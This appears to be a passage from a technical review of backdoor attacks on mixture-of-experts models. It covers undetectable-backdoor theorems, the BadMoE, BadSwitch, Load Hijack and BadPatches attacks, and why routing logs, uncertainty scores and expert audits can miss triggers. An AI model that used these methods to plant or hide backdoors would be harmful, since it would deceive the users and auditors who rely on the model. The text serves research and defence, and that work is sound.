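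Some designs go further and treat low uncertainty as a reason to trust an expert. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (Toure, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines separately trained networks for analysing time series, such as sound recordings and electricity use. The system divides each network's epistemic uncertainty on a new dataset by its uncertainty on its own training data. It then selects the networks with the lowest ratios and weights them in inverse proportion to those ratios. For instance, two networks with ratios of 1.0 and 0.25 would get weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

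This method chooses networks once per dataset, whereas a language model's router chooses experts for every token. On seven new datasets, it was about as accurate as choosing networks by the similarity of their training data, and it reduced average ECE from 0.086 to 0.072. But a tampered network that was unusually certain about the new data would get more influence. If its supplier also reported a reference value ten times too high, the ratio would be a tenth of its correct value. The method is reasonable for choosing among untampered experts with accurate reference values, but risky if their suppliers are unknown.

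### Copies of one checkpoint can share a backdoor

Disagreement among models reveals a backdoor only if some of them lack it. Suppose a developer downloads a tampered checkpoint, fine-tunes five copies on different data and treats them as an ensemble. If the backdoor survives fine-tuning in all five, they may all predict the attacker's label, and their mutual information is then close to zero.

Monte Carlo dropout has a similar weakness, because all its samples come from one set of weights. If the backdoor is spread over many units, most samples will probably keep it. Randomness in the router alone changes even less, since the experts' weights are the same in every run. In the example with a score of 5, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score would almost never push the infected expert out of the top two.

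This argument assumes that the backdoor survives fine-tuning or dropout, which isn't certain. Fine-tuning might weaken it in some copies, and the copies' predictions would then differ. A backdoor that relies on a few units would also work in some dropout samples and fail in others.

An ensemble resists backdoors better when its models have separate origins. Suppose four clean models give the attacker's label a probability of 0.05 and one tampered model gives it 0.99. The mutual information is 0.38, a clear warning, and a majority vote still returns the right answer. If each of five models independently has a 10% chance of carrying the same backdoor, the chance that at least three carry it is under 1%. If all five descend from one checkpoint that has a 10% chance of carrying the backdoor, the chance that they all start with it is also 10%.

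Training truly independent models is expensive because it takes several complete training runs on separately sourced data. Language models from different companies may also learn from many of the same web pages, so a poisoned page could reach all of them. Using models from different developers still helps against an attacker who tampers with only one developer's checkpoint.

### Some backdoors escape every efficient query test

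The arguments so far concern particular scores. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more general result using digital signatures, which let computers check who issued a message. The owner of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public verification key. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key.

The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model returns the output that the attacker encoded in the message; otherwise, it returns the original model's output. To activate the backdoor, the attacker changes at most *n* + 1 bits of an input, where *n* is the length of the signature.

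The paper first explains the idea with a simpler check, in which the attacker chooses whether each of *n* sums over parts of the input must be odd or even. A random input passes with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. With *n* = 128, a tester who tried a billion random inputs would have about a 3 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of finding one that passes. However, anyone who reads the weights could learn to use this simpler backdoor. Signatures prevent that, because the model contains only the public key.

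The theorem states that, for every training procedure, there is a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect through queries. It has several conditions:

- Strongly unforgeable signature schemes must exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on these.
- The tester must run in polynomial time, so that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the security parameter. A tester with unlimited computing power could find a valid signature by trying every possibility.
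- The tester may send inputs and read outputs, but may not inspect the weights and doesn't have the signing key.
- Inputs must be long enough to hold a signature.

"Every training procedure" includes procedures that produce perfectly calibrated models. On any input the tester can feasibly find, the backdoored model's output equals the original's, so their ECE and entropy on those inputs are the same. On a triggered input, the backdoored model can give the attacker's chosen output with complete confidence. In the paper's version for numerical predictions, outputs between −1 and 1 stand for probabilities, and the model returns exactly −1 or 1 on a triggered input.

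The theorem doesn't cover testers who inspect the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that inspection may reveal the signature check. Their second construction resists inspection but applies to much simpler models, which have one hidden layer of random weights and train only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient test can tell these weights from ordinary random numbers. The attacker can then reverse the model's answer by adding a secret vector to an input.

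*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this result requires a single layer with weights from a known random distribution. A trained language model has many layers, and nobody knows exactly what distribution its weights would follow without a backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) raises a further objection to the lattice-based version. Someone without the secret can efficiently find even stronger ways to mislead the model, so the secret gives the attacker less of an advantage than the proof might suggest.

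Later constructions cover more kinds of models but have different restrictions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectability under full inspection to networks that contain obfuscated programs, whose code is deliberately unreadable. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this obfuscation is far from practical and that even models without a backdoor would have to contain it.

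Their own construction works for deep networks, and even an observer with unlimited computing power cannot reliably tell the backdoored weights from honest ones. The construction requires a frozen random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. It also plants a different kind of backdoor, one that makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. None of these proofs shows that a backdoor in an ordinary trained MoE model can stay hidden from someone who inspects all of the model's weights.

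Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can modify any network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes its weights. The construction is deliberately artificial, and a developer might notice that training has no effect. It shows only that fine-tuning cannot remove every possible backdoor.

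### Finding a backdoor is harder than flagging a trigger

The theorem concerns a tester who has to find a backdoor without an example of the trigger. Monitoring a running system is easier, because the attacker must eventually send it a triggered input. It is much easier with the signature backdoor, because a defender who can read the weights and finds the verification key can check every input for a valid signature. This catches each use of the backdoor, even though the defender can't produce a trigger.

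*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models the monitor's task as a game. The attacker picks an original function and a distribution of inputs, from which a trigger is drawn at random. The attacker then supplies a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

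Their defence uses disagreement between models. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, trains a new predictor on it, and uses that predictor to predict the answer for the incoming input. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing any altered answer, so the prediction nearly always reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote contradicts the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

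The defence works if the original function is simple enough to learn from small samples. Christiano and colleagues measure this simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way. With unlimited computation, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the 50% of a blind guess. If ε is one in a million, the chance of failure is on the order of 0.1% for a VC dimension of 1,000, but for a VC dimension of a billion the defender can do no better than guess in the worst case. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so the result offers them little protection.

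Christiano and colleagues prove that, with realistic limits on computation, defence is possible for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently, and for small decision trees when all inputs are equally likely. Under cryptographic assumptions, it is impossible for general circuits of moderate size. The positive results assume that the trigger is random. If attackers could choose their own trigger, as they usually can in practice, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy for the defence to work in general.

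These results rule out a guarantee, but they don't make uncertainty scores useless. The proofs show that some backdoors escape detection, while known attacks on MoE models mostly use ordinary training and may leave traces in confidence, routing or disagreement. A monitor that catches 60% of triggered inputs could be well worth running if false alarms are easy to handle. But a low uncertainty score is evidence of a clean input only if someone has measured how the score behaves on backdoored models, including models that attackers trained to keep it low.

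## Experiments in which the attacker releases the whole model

An attacker who releases a whole checkpoint can change any weight in it, but BadMoE changes only two experts in one layer and makes small adjustments to the attention layers. The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper, from April 2025, reported a single value for each experiment. The current version reports averages over three random seeds and adds tests that remove the infected experts from the attacked model, which makes it much better evidence about what the experts do.

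### How BadMoE plants a backdoor

The attacker starts by choosing a target task, such as labelling film reviews, and runs ordinary prompts from that task through the model to see which experts the router picks. Each expert *i* in a layer gets a usage score:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{s=1}^{Q}\frac{1}{L_s}\sum_{j=1}^{L_s}\mathbf{1}\big[\,i \in T(x_{s,j})\,\big]$$

*Q* is the number of prompts, *L*ₛ is the number of tokens in prompt *s*, and the bold **1** equals 1 if the router picks the expert for that token and 0 otherwise. If the router picks an expert for 5 of 50 tokens in one prompt and 1 of 20 in another, the expert's usage score is the average of 0.10 and 0.05, or 0.075. The attacker selects the two experts with the lowest scores.

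The average score depends only on the architecture because the router picks a fixed number of experts per token. The average is 25% in Mixtral-8x7B (2 of 8 experts), 12.5% in OLMoE-1B-7B (8 of 64) and 9.4% in DeepSeek-MoE-16B (6 of 64, not counting two shared experts). The first version of the paper called the selected experts "dormant", but in Mixtral each already processes about 20% of clean tokens. The current version calls them "task-underutilized", which is more accurate.

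In the second stage, the attacker searches for a short trigger that the unchanged router already sends to these two experts, repeatedly replacing tokens in a candidate phrase with others that raise the probability the router assigns to those experts. Gibberish would stand out in a prompt, so the attacker also prefers candidates that are about as predictable to a small language model as ordinary text from the task. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that routing depends more on the token itself than on its context. If so, the trigger should reach the same experts wherever it appears in a prompt.

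Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the model on a dataset in which 99% of the examples are clean and 1% pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen output. The training updates the two selected experts and a set of adapters, which are small trainable additions to the attention layers. All the other experts in the attacked layer stay frozen. The two selected experts make up 0.8% of the experts in Mixtral's 32 MoE layers and 0.2% of those in OLMoE's 16.

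### Success rates and clean accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested five attack targets. In three of them, the trigger makes the model choose a fixed label for the sentiment, topic or emotion of a text. In the other two, it makes the model open its reply with a set phrase, such as an insult, or refuse a request it would normally answer. The attack success rate was about 98 to 100% on most combinations of model and task.

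The clearest exception was emotion classification with Mixtral, where the average ASR was 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 18.4 percentage points across seeds. Runs at 43%, 62% and 80%, for example, would give about those figures. In the first version, the same model scored 91.56% on its emotion task. Wang and colleagues revised much of the set-up between versions, so seeds may not explain the whole drop, but one number isn't enough to judge this attack. The cause of the weak result is also uncertain. Mixtral's infected experts process many clean tokens, and training on those might weaken the backdoor, but the same would apply to Mixtral's other tasks, where the attack works well.

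The attacked models' clean accuracy was close to that of models fine-tuned the same way without poisoned examples. This is the right comparison because fine-tuning on a task improves accuracy whether or not it also plants a backdoor. In the first version, Wang and colleagues compared attacked models with the original checkpoints. The original DeepSeek-MoE labelled 12.00% of film reviews correctly and the attacked one labelled 97.62% correctly, so someone who tried both on this task would have found the attacked model far better.

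The backdoor also did little harm to performance on tasks the attacker hadn't trained for. On dialogue summarization, the attacked Mixtral scored 0.39 points below its cleanly fine-tuned counterpart on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary on a 100-point scale. On product classification, the attacked OLMoE lost 2.83 percentage points of accuracy. OLMoE also kept most of its performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on the coding test HumanEval.

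### Are the infected experts necessary or sufficient?

A high attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show which part of the model contains the backdoor. The attention adapters also learn from the poisoned examples, so the backdoor might be entirely in them rather than in the infected experts. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only the experts in models that were already backdoored.

| Change to the attacked model | Input | Attacker's output |
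|---|---|---|
| None | Triggered | 196 to 199 of 200 |
| Original experts put back | Triggered | 0 of 200 |
| Infected experts silenced | Triggered | 0 of 200 |
| Infected experts forced to run | Clean | None |

The infected experts are therefore necessary for the backdoor in these models. Silencing them would be weaker evidence on its own, because removing two experts might damage the model too much for it to produce the attacker's output. Restoring the original experts rules this out because it puts working parts back. The attention adapters stay in place during this test and the backdoor still disappears, so they can't produce it alone. Zero successes in 200 inputs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.9% (the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval), far below the original 98% or more.

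The backdoor needs the two experts because of how these particular models learned the task. In the first version, the rival attacks trained only attention adapters, and several exceeded 98% on film reviews, so an attacker can evidently plant a backdoor in an MoE model through attention alone. When training also updates two experts, the model comes to depend on them.

When testers forced clean inputs through the infected experts, the model never produced the attacker's output, so running those experts isn't enough to trigger the backdoor. An expert's output depends on the vector it receives, and clean text produces different vectors from text with a trigger. The training also includes 99 clean examples for every poisoned one, which teaches the infected experts to process clean vectors correctly. In Mixtral, each infected expert trains on many clean tokens, since a clean prompt of 50 tokens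 sends about ten to each of them.

The attention layers probably help make the triggered vectors recognisable. In *Capacity Overflow*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in MoE image classifiers and trained the attention block just before the attacked experts along with them. They explain that otherwise the experts have to learn the trigger from vectors that haven't been trained to represent it, which makes the attack much less effective. The comparison is indirect because their models process images, but their finding fits the result of the forcing test. The router activates the infected experts, and the trigger's trace in the vector lets them distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones.

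A defender is therefore unlikely to expose a backdoor like BadMoE by forcing clean prompts through every expert in turn, and an expert that behaves well on all its everyday inputs may still be infected.

### Routing traces and how averages hide them

BadMoE's trigger works partly by changing the route, so a log of routing decisions might reveal it. But when Wang and colleagues added the trigger to prompts, the infected pair's average router probability rose by only 0.29 to 0.51 percentage points.

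But the average covers every token in the prompt, and only a few of them belong to the trigger. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, two of which form the trigger. If the infected experts together receive 3% of the router's probability on ordinary tokens and 25% on trigger tokens, the average over the prompt is (98 × 3% + 2 × 25%) / 100 = 3.44%. That is only 0.44 percentage points above the usual level, within the range that Wang and colleagues measured, even though the probability on the trigger tokens is more than eight times as high as usual. A monitor that stores the highest value for any token would record the 25%, but it might also flag rare words in harmless prompts.

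An expert's selection rate can change more than its average probability. One infected expert in OLMoE went from processing 1.87% of tokens to 7.80%, about four times as many. An expert is either selected for a token or not, and OLMoE's router picks eight experts for each token, so an expert can be selected with a probability of just a few per cent. If the infected expert's probability rises from 1% to 7% on 6% of the tokens, that can account for the whole increase in its selection rate while raising its average probability by only 0.36 percentage points.

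Even at 7.80% of tokens, the infected OLMoE expert is used less than the average expert, which processes 12.5%. When Wang and colleagues ran the attacked models only on film reviews containing the trigger, the infected experts were still used less than the median expert. A search for unusually heavily used experts would therefore miss them. Comparing each expert with its own normal rate works better in principle, but triggers are likely to be rare in real traffic. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger and prompts are of similar length, the OLMoE expert's overall rate rises only from 1.87% to about 1.876%.

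The trace is much larger when the attacker wants to slow a model down. *Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Load Hijack, an attack that changes only the router's weights. Companies often spread a large model's experts over several graphics processors (GPUs), and each layer has to wait for the busiest one. The trigger redirects the rest of the prompt to experts on a single GPU. Across three families of MoE models and four text datasets, 92.3 to 95.6% of assignments in triggered prompts went to the target experts. On ordinary prompts, the share stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the original model's.

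In a live test with Mixtral on four GPUs, the trigger raised the 99th-percentile wait for the first token to 1.43 times normal and cut the number of tokens processed per second to 0.86 times normal. BadMoE can leave a much fainter trace than this attack because changing the output takes only a few well-placed tokens, whereas overloading a GPU takes most of the prompt.

As in the earlier four-expert example, the Load Hijack trigger lowers entropy, so a monitor that looks only for high values would miss it. Zhang and colleagues measured how evenly Mixtral's assignments were distributed over its eight experts. The trigger lowered the entropy of that distribution from near its maximum of 2.08 to 0.96. They computed this entropy over many tokens together, so it differs from the routing entropy of a single router decision.

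When Zhang and colleagues trained Load Hijack by rewarding the router only for sending triggered prompts to the target experts, the router sent every ordinary prompt there as well. Further training brought ordinary routing back to normal, but Mixtral's perplexity on ordinary web text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, still rose from 9.10 to 12.20. Its accuracy on two multiple-choice tests fell by only 0.4 percentage points, so a user who checked only those tests would probably have missed the damage.

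### Does the backdoor ever go off by accident?

Someone could discover a backdoor if it sometimes activates on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues checked for this using 2,464 inputs without the trigger: 300 in 15 languages, 164 coding problems, 500 chat prompts, 100 long documents and 1,400 examples from seven other datasets. They used the version of the backdoor that makes the model start its reply with a fixed insult, and counted the replies that began with it.

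OLMoE and Mixtral never produced the insult. DeepSeek-MoE produced it once, on a news item, a rate of 0.041%. At that rate, a tester who ran 1,000 ordinary prompts would have about a one in three chance of seeing it, and might mistake a single rude reply for a glitch.

A test of 2,464 prompts is large enough to rule out frequent accidental insults, but a busy service handles far more prompts than that. For OLMoE and Mixtral, the 95% confidence interval allows a true rate of up to 0.156%, or 1,560 insults per million prompts. The count also leaves out any subtler changes in the replies. Still, the backdoor depends closely on its trigger, and finding it through ordinary use would be slow.

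A backdoor can also stay silent when its trigger is present. In Zou and colleagues' attack on image classifiers, the trigger works only when the model processes many images at once. Vision MoE models often limit how many tokens each expert may handle, and any tokens over the limit skip the expert. The limit is:

$$C = \frac{N}{E} \times c_f$$

*N* is the number of tokens in the batch, *E* is the number of experts and *c*<sub>*f*</sub> is the capacity factor, which the operator can change without retraining. With 3,200 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.05, each expert can take 420 tokens, slightly more than the 400 it would get if the router picked one expert per token and spread the tokens evenly. With a factor of 0.5, each expert can take only 200, so half the tokens skip the layer.

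The attacker plants the backdoor in an early layer and trains a deeper MoE layer to cancel it. The trigger has no effect as long as every token gets through the deeper layer, but the cancellation fails when many tokens skip it. Zou and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 76 to 87% with large batches and below 9% with small ones. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the unattacked model's. A tester who knew the trigger but tried only a few images at a time could easily conclude that the model was safe.

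This attack leaves a trace outside the weights, in the model's configuration. Each expert's token limit grows in proportion to the batch, so large batches don't cause an overflow by themselves. The attacker has to supply a configuration that lowers the capacity factor for large batches and drops the most informative tokens first. Operators adjust capacity to the workload, so lowering the capacity factor looks normal, but dropping the most informative tokens first is hard to justify. A user who replaced the supplied configuration with a standard one might disable the attack without knowing it.

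### How much does the attack depend on MoE structure?

Wang and colleagues designed BadMoE around underused experts and a trigger fitted to the router. An attack that uses neither often doesn't do much worse, which suggests that these two choices aren't essential.

Ordinary fixed triggers also reach a high ASR on many tasks. When the task was to make Mixtral reply in a chosen way, a rare-word trigger succeeded 97.5% of the time, two other attacks developed for dense language models reached 96.5% and 99.0%, and BadMoE reached 100%. BadMoE's lead over the next best attack amounts to two of the 200 test prompts. An attack that edits the model's weights directly reached only 57.5%. All five attacks had similar scores for the quality of replies to clean prompts.

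The choice of experts also matters less than the design suggests. When Wang and colleagues infected heavily used experts instead of underused ones, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 84.5 to 100%. In the first version, picking the experts at random lowered the ASR on news topics from 100% to 99.38% in Mixtral and 98.62% in OLMoE. Replacing the fitted trigger with a rare word lowered it more, to 96.00% and 89.38%.

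A backdoor may be just as easy to hide in busy experts as in underused ones. In one experiment in the current version of their paper, Wang and colleagues infected two experts that the router rarely picked for general chat prompts but picked more than any others for dialogue summaries. The backdoor worked on 99.8% of triggered chat prompts. The summaries showed no visible loss of quality, apparently because the clean part of the training data had taught these experts to do their normal work well enough. An audit that concentrates on rarely used experts could therefore miss a backdoor in a busy one.

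Some evidence favours the MoE-specific design, mostly from harder tests in the first version. On long film reviews, the rival attacks had an ASR of roughly 50 to 66%, while BadMoE scored 98 to 100%. A model that ignored the trigger would score about 50% if half of the reviews were already positive, so most of the rival attacks may have had no effect. When the testers reworded the instruction around each short review, the ASR of a rare-word trigger in Mixtral fell from 98.75% to 9.62%, while BadMoE's fell only from 100% to 98.38%. Users' prompts rarely match the ones that the attacker trained on, so this would be an advantage in practice.

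These comparisons aren't entirely fair, because only BadMoE could train two experts. Wang and colleagues tried to address this with a version that trained all the experts in one layer on a rare-word trigger. It either damaged clean performance or failed to plant a reliable backdoor, which suggests that more trainable weights alone don't explain BadMoE's lead. But they used the same training settings for both attacks, and settings that suit two experts may not suit a whole layer. The fitted trigger probably makes BadMoE more robust, but the evidence that an attacker needs underused experts is much weaker.

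### Access, fixed outputs and the size of the models

BadMoE requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights, follow its routing decisions and compute gradients. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's private model therefore cannot use this attack. The trigger is also specific to one checkpoint. If someone else has fine-tuned the model, its routing may have changed. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the old trigger would still work, so the attacker might have to repeat the search.

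The outputs are simple and fixed in advance, such as a label, a set phrase or a refusal. They are easy to count, and some could do harm, for instance if a model that screens complaints marked every complaint containing the trigger as satisfied. But the experiments don't show that two infected experts could make a model behave in more complicated ways, such as writing subtly insecure code that suits each new request.

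The models are also older and fairly small by current standards. Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-MoE 16.4 billion and OLMoE 6.9 billion, all far fewer than Kimi K3. Wang and colleagues haven't examined how the attack scales beyond these models. Kimi K3's layers offer many more underused experts to choose from, but clean experts may also dilute the effect of infected ones more. The attacker might then have to infect more than two experts, which would leave more changes for an auditor to find.

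## Experiments that tie the trigger to a route

In BadMoE, the attacker looks for a trigger that suits the existing router. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, proposed BadSwitch, which instead forces triggered inputs to use only a chosen group of experts. BadSwitch had high success rates in their own tests, but it almost never worked when Wang and colleagues tried it with ordinary routing.

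### How BadSwitch chooses its experts

The attacker first trains the model on a mixture of clean examples and examples with a temporary trigger. During this training, the attacker records each expert's gradient, the vector that determines how training adjusts the expert's weights. Averaging over the training steps gives two vectors per expert, *g*<sub>*t*</sub> for triggered examples and *g*<sub>*c*</sub> for clean ones. The expert's sensitivity score is:

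$$\text{score} = \|g_t - g_c\| + \alpha\,\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|g_c\| + \epsilon}$$

The first term is large when the gradients *g*<sub>*t*</sub> and *g*<sub>*c*</sub> differ in direction or length. The second is large when *g*<sub>*t*</sub>, the gradient from triggered examples, is much longer than *g*<sub>*c*</sub>. α sets the weight of the second term, and a tiny ε prevents division by zero. With α = 0.5, an expert with *g*<sub>*t*</sub> = (3, 0) and *g*<sub>*c*</sub> = (1, 0) scores 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, while an expert with both gradients equal to (1, 0) scores 0.5.

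In each layer, the attacker selects the experts with the highest scores, three times as many as the router normally picks per token. That means 3 of 8 experts in Google's Switch Transformer, 12 of 60 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 18 of 64 in DeepSeekMoE. DeepSeekMoE has 27 such layers, so the attacker selects 486 experts, whereas BadMoE changes two.

The same training run also produces the final trigger. The attacker adds an adjustable vector to every poisoned input and trains it along with the model, then finds the three tokens whose vectors are most similar to it. The attacker inserts these tokens into the text at random positions.

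Finally, the attacker trains the model again with a new routing rule. On triggered examples, the router can choose only from the selected group, while on clean examples it can choose any expert. The attacker poisons half of the training examples, compared with 1% in BadMoE. An attacker who trains the model privately can do this, but someone who only contributes to another developer's dataset could hardly supply half of it.

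### Success rates and uneven settings

Zhao and colleagues tested BadSwitch on two classification tasks:

| Model | Task | Accuracy after clean training | Clean accuracy after attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | Film reviews | 86.25% | 86.75% | 90.39% |
| Switch Transformer | News topics | 88.25% | 91.46% | 99.50% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Film reviews | 94.95% | 93.64% | 98.89% |
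| Qwen1.5-MoE | News topics | 88.89% | 75.00% | 100.00% |
| DeepSeekMoE | Film reviews | 71.72% | 94.55% | 100.00% |
| DeepSeekMoE | News topics | 63.64% | 54.17% | 100.00% |

The ASR is high throughout, but clean accuracy ranges from 94.55% down to 54.17%, and a news classifier at the low end of that range would not stay in use for long. The DeepSeekMoE comparison is also hard to interpret because the clean training seems to have gone badly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-MoE-16B on clean data from the same two datasets and reached 97.8% on film reviews and 92.3% on news topics.

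On text-generation tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 52.85% and 100%. In one of the harder tests, the backdoored Switch Transformer had to change people, places, numbers or opinions in its summaries of news articles, rather than just output a fixed phrase. It did so on 60% of triggered inputs.

The results depend on the settings in ways that are hard to explain. Zhao and colleagues varied the size of the selected group in Switch Transformer, using film reviews:

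| Experts in the group (of 8) | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.90% | 72.73% |
| 2 | 50.12% | 100.00% |
| 3 | 86.75% | 90.39% |
| 5 | 53.49% | 70.12% |
| 8 | 88.92% | 87.01% |

With two experts, the model behaves much like one that labels every review "positive", which would have an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of about 50%. With eight, the group contains every expert, so the routing rule has no effect. The attack still succeeds 87.01% of the time, and clean accuracy is the highest in the table. Compared with using all eight, restricting the route to three experts raises ASR by about three percentage points and lowers clean accuracy by about two.

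Differences that small may be noise. Three of the paper's experiments appear to include the same default settings, with half the examples poisoned, three experts in the group and α = 0.5, yet their ASRs were 90.39%, 78.44% and 69.87%. The ASR also varied erratically with the share of poisoned data. In the final training stage, it was 87.79% with 10% poisoned data, 47.62% with 20% and 87.79% again with 70%.

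The best evidence for the sensitivity score is a comparison with groups of experts that Zhao and colleagues picked at random. The most sensitive experts had an ASR of 90.39%, while two random groups had 53.42% and 42.03%. But both random groups also had a much lower ASR than the model had with no restriction on its experts. Forcing triggered inputs through the wrong experts seems to weaken the backdoor, and choosing sensitive experts seems to mostly avoid this effect.

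### The re-test with ordinary routing

BadSwitch's routing rule depends on identifying which inputs contain the trigger. This is easy during training, because the attacker knows which examples are poisoned. Zhao and colleagues state that the rule applies when a trigger "is detected", but their method section describes no component that detects it. A checkpoint normally contains only weights and settings, so standard serving software would not apply the rule. The attacker would have to supply custom code with the model and persuade users to run it.

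Wang and colleagues therefore tested an adapted BadSwitch without the rule. They kept the 50% poisoning ratio, the three-token trigger and the group size of three times the number of experts per token, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Across three models and six tests, the ASR ranged from 0.0% to 15.7%. On film reviews with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, it was 9.3%, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported 100% for DeepSeekMoE with the same dataset and target label.

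Even these low figures probably overstate the backdoor's effect, because they include ordinary mistakes. The re-test found little sign that the trigger did anything. The highest ASR, 15.7%, came from OLMoE on emotion classification, where the model also got 16.0% of clean inputs wrong. For Mixtral on film reviews, the ASR was 6.4% and the clean error rate was 4.5%.

Control of the serving code could explain the gap. If every poisoned example takes a restricted route during training, later layers can use the route to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. The model can then learn to respond mostly to the route rather than to the trigger's words. Ordinary routing removes this signal, and the trigger tokens alone may not reproduce it. BadSwitch's training has no term that rewards the router for choosing the selected experts on its own, so there is little reason to expect the router to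 do so.

This explanation is plausible, but two results don't fit it well. First, the selected group in Mixtral contains six of the eight experts in each layer, so a router choosing at random would still make 75% of its assignments within the group, and at least a weak backdoor might survive. Second, Zhao and colleagues measured 87.01% with all eight experts in the group. The rule had no effect in that run, so the backdoor should work just as well with ordinary routing. However, that run used Switch Transformer, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

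Wang and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since BadSwitch competes with their own BadMoE. They chose how to adapt BadSwitch to new models, and a less careful adaptation would also have produced a low ASR. Their comparison includes only the version without the routing rule. Running the same trained models with the rule switched on would show whether the low ASR came from the missing rule or a failed adaptation.

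The re-test is still the more relevant evidence for someone who downloads a checkpoint and runs it with standard software, because it matches that situation. The original results are more relevant to Zhao and colleagues' scenario, in which a company runs a review-writing assistant and secretly sells favourable reviews, because such a company controls the serving code. Zhao and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a developer plants a secret trigger to recognise stolen copies of a model. The backdoor would then have to work without the rule, because a thief would run the copy on other software.

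The two groups also disagree about how conspicuous BadSwitch's triggers are. Zhao and colleagues describe them as semantically plausible. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model, and found that the triggers raised it on short film reviews from 847 for clean text to between 2,259 and 2,878. With BadMoE's triggers, it was between 695 and 954. The comparison favors BadMoE because its attacker uses GPT-2's perplexity to choose the trigger. But that doesn't explain BadSwitch's large rise over clean text, which a defender could look for.

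### BadPatches: putting the trigger where the router looks

An attacker can also exploit routing by contributing training data, without handling any weights. *BadPatches* (te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, May 2025, later revised) studied image classifiers that divide each image into patches and route them to experts. V-MoE, the largest of the four models studied, divides an image into 576 patches.

Some of these models save computation by discarding the patches with the lowest router scores. V-MoE processes 50% of the patches, E³ 30% and pMoE 25%, while ViMoE processes them all. The remaining patches mostly show foreground objects and edges. A trigger in an empty corner may therefore never reach an expert, and a large trigger may be split across several patches.

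BadPatches places small, complete copies of the trigger in the patches that the router is most likely to keep. The attacker can find these patches without using the router. A standard image-processing method estimates how much each pixel stands out from its surroundings, and the attacker picks the patches with the highest total values. The attacker also relabels the poisoned images as the target class.

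The tests covered three types of trigger: a black square, a faint overlay of another picture, and a slight warping of the image. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.01% to 5%. For the square, te Lintelo and colleagues kept the number of altered pixels equal, comparing one square in the corner with 16 tiny squares on the most prominent patches:

| Model | Patches processed | ASR at 0.05%: corner / BadPatches | ASR at 2%: corner / BadPatches |
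|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE | 50% | 1.6% / 84.5% | 96.2% / 99.1% |
| E³ | 30% | 82.5% / 92.1% | 94.3% / 98.5% |
| ViMoE | 100% | 15.6% / 87.1% | 95.8% / 99.7% |
| pMoE | 25% | 58.5% / 96.6% | 99.7% / 100.0% |

At 2% poisoning, BadPatches reached a 100% attack success rate (ASR) with the overlay on three of the four models, but the ordinary overlay already reached 96.8 to 99.5%. BadPatches has a much larger advantage when the attacker can poison only a few images or uses the warped trigger. On V-MoE at 2% poisoning, warping only the prominent patches raised the ASR to 95.8%, from 32.1% with ordinary warping. At the poisoning rates with the highest ASR, clean accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points.

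The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the model divides its images. With 0.1% poisoning on V-MoE, the square's ASR was 93.3% when the attacker assumed the correct 576 patches and 88.4% when the attacker assumed 64. The ordinary corner square's ASR rose from 63.6% with 576 patches to 81.5% with 16 larger ones. A large patch is more likely to contain both the trigger and part of an object, so the router is more likely to keep it.

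These results show that the placement of the trigger matters, but they don't establish that routing is the reason. If discarded patches were the main obstacle, BadPatches should help most in models that discard the most. But at 0.05% poisoning, it gained 71.5 percentage points on ViMoE, which discards no patches, and only 9.6 on E³, which discards 70% of them. The models use different datasets, so the comparison is rough. Another possible explanation is that 16 copies of a trigger on the main object are easier to learn than one in a corner, even for a dense model. Testing a dense vision model would have helped separate the two explanations, but te Lintelo and colleagues didn't test one.

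The results at the lowest poisoning rates also call for caution. The researchers trained E³ on Imagenette, which has roughly 9,500 training images, so a rate of 0.01% means about one poisoned image. Even the ordinary corner square had an ASR of 26.2% at that rate. That is a surprisingly strong effect for a single image, and other researchers should try to reproduce it.

### Backdoors in the router's own weights

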